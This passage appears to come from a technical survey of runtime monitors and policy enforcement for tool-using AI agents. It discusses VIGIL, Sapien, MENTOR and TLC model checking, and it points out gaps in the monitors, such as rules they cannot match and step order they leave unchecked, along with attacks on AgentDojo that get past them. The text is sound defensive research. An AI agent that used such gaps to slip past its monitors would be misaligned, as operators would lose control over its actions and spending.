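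The translation also uses only names that occur in the run, so if the agent skips a required approval, the translator has no approval action to name. The policy language handles this correctly by treating the missing action as an empty set, so the payment breaks the rule. But Li and colleagues say that the software reports rules it can't match to the run as unsupported. An operator should test this case, because a skipped approval is the violation the rule is meant to catch.

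VIGIL takes an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds for translation and 0.27 for the solver. Li and colleagues call this negligible, but it covers only one check of a finished run. Blocking bad calls requires a check before each relevant call. With 50 such calls, translating the rules each time would add more than three and a half minutes. Reusing the translated rules would reduce this to about 17 seconds, provided they still fit when the agent starts using new tools.

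These experiments test detection on recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent can finish its task after VIGIL blocks a call. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured task completion with live agents. Before a task begins, a language model writes a policy from the user's request, and Sapien turns it into an automaton that rejects any call outside the permitted sequences. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. Even assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks.

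### One observed run and all the modelled ones

If the two purchasing agents happen to buy one after the other, a monitor detects no violation, even though the agents overspend in four of the six possible interleavings. TLC finds this fault before deployment, but it explores only the behavior in the specification. If the specification omits an agent's ability to pay twice, TLC misses the second payment, while a monitor can block it when it happens.

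Like Dogwood's running total, a monitor can stop the race between the two agents only if it covers both and counts each payment before allowing the next. Even then, it helps only with the rules it checks, and the monitor Xia and colleagues built for TraceFix doesn't check the order of steps.

Blocking a call can also stall the agents. Suppose B holds a lock when the monitor rejects its payment, and B keeps retrying while A waits for the lock. Every completed action is safe, but neither agent makes progress. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien doesn't guarantee progress. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that tells the agent which call to make first and prevents it from ending the task while required steps remain. This stops an early exit, but it can't make B release the lock. To look for such stalls before deployment, an engineer can add "the monitor rejects the call" to the specification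 as a possible outcome and have TLC check that both agents can still finish.
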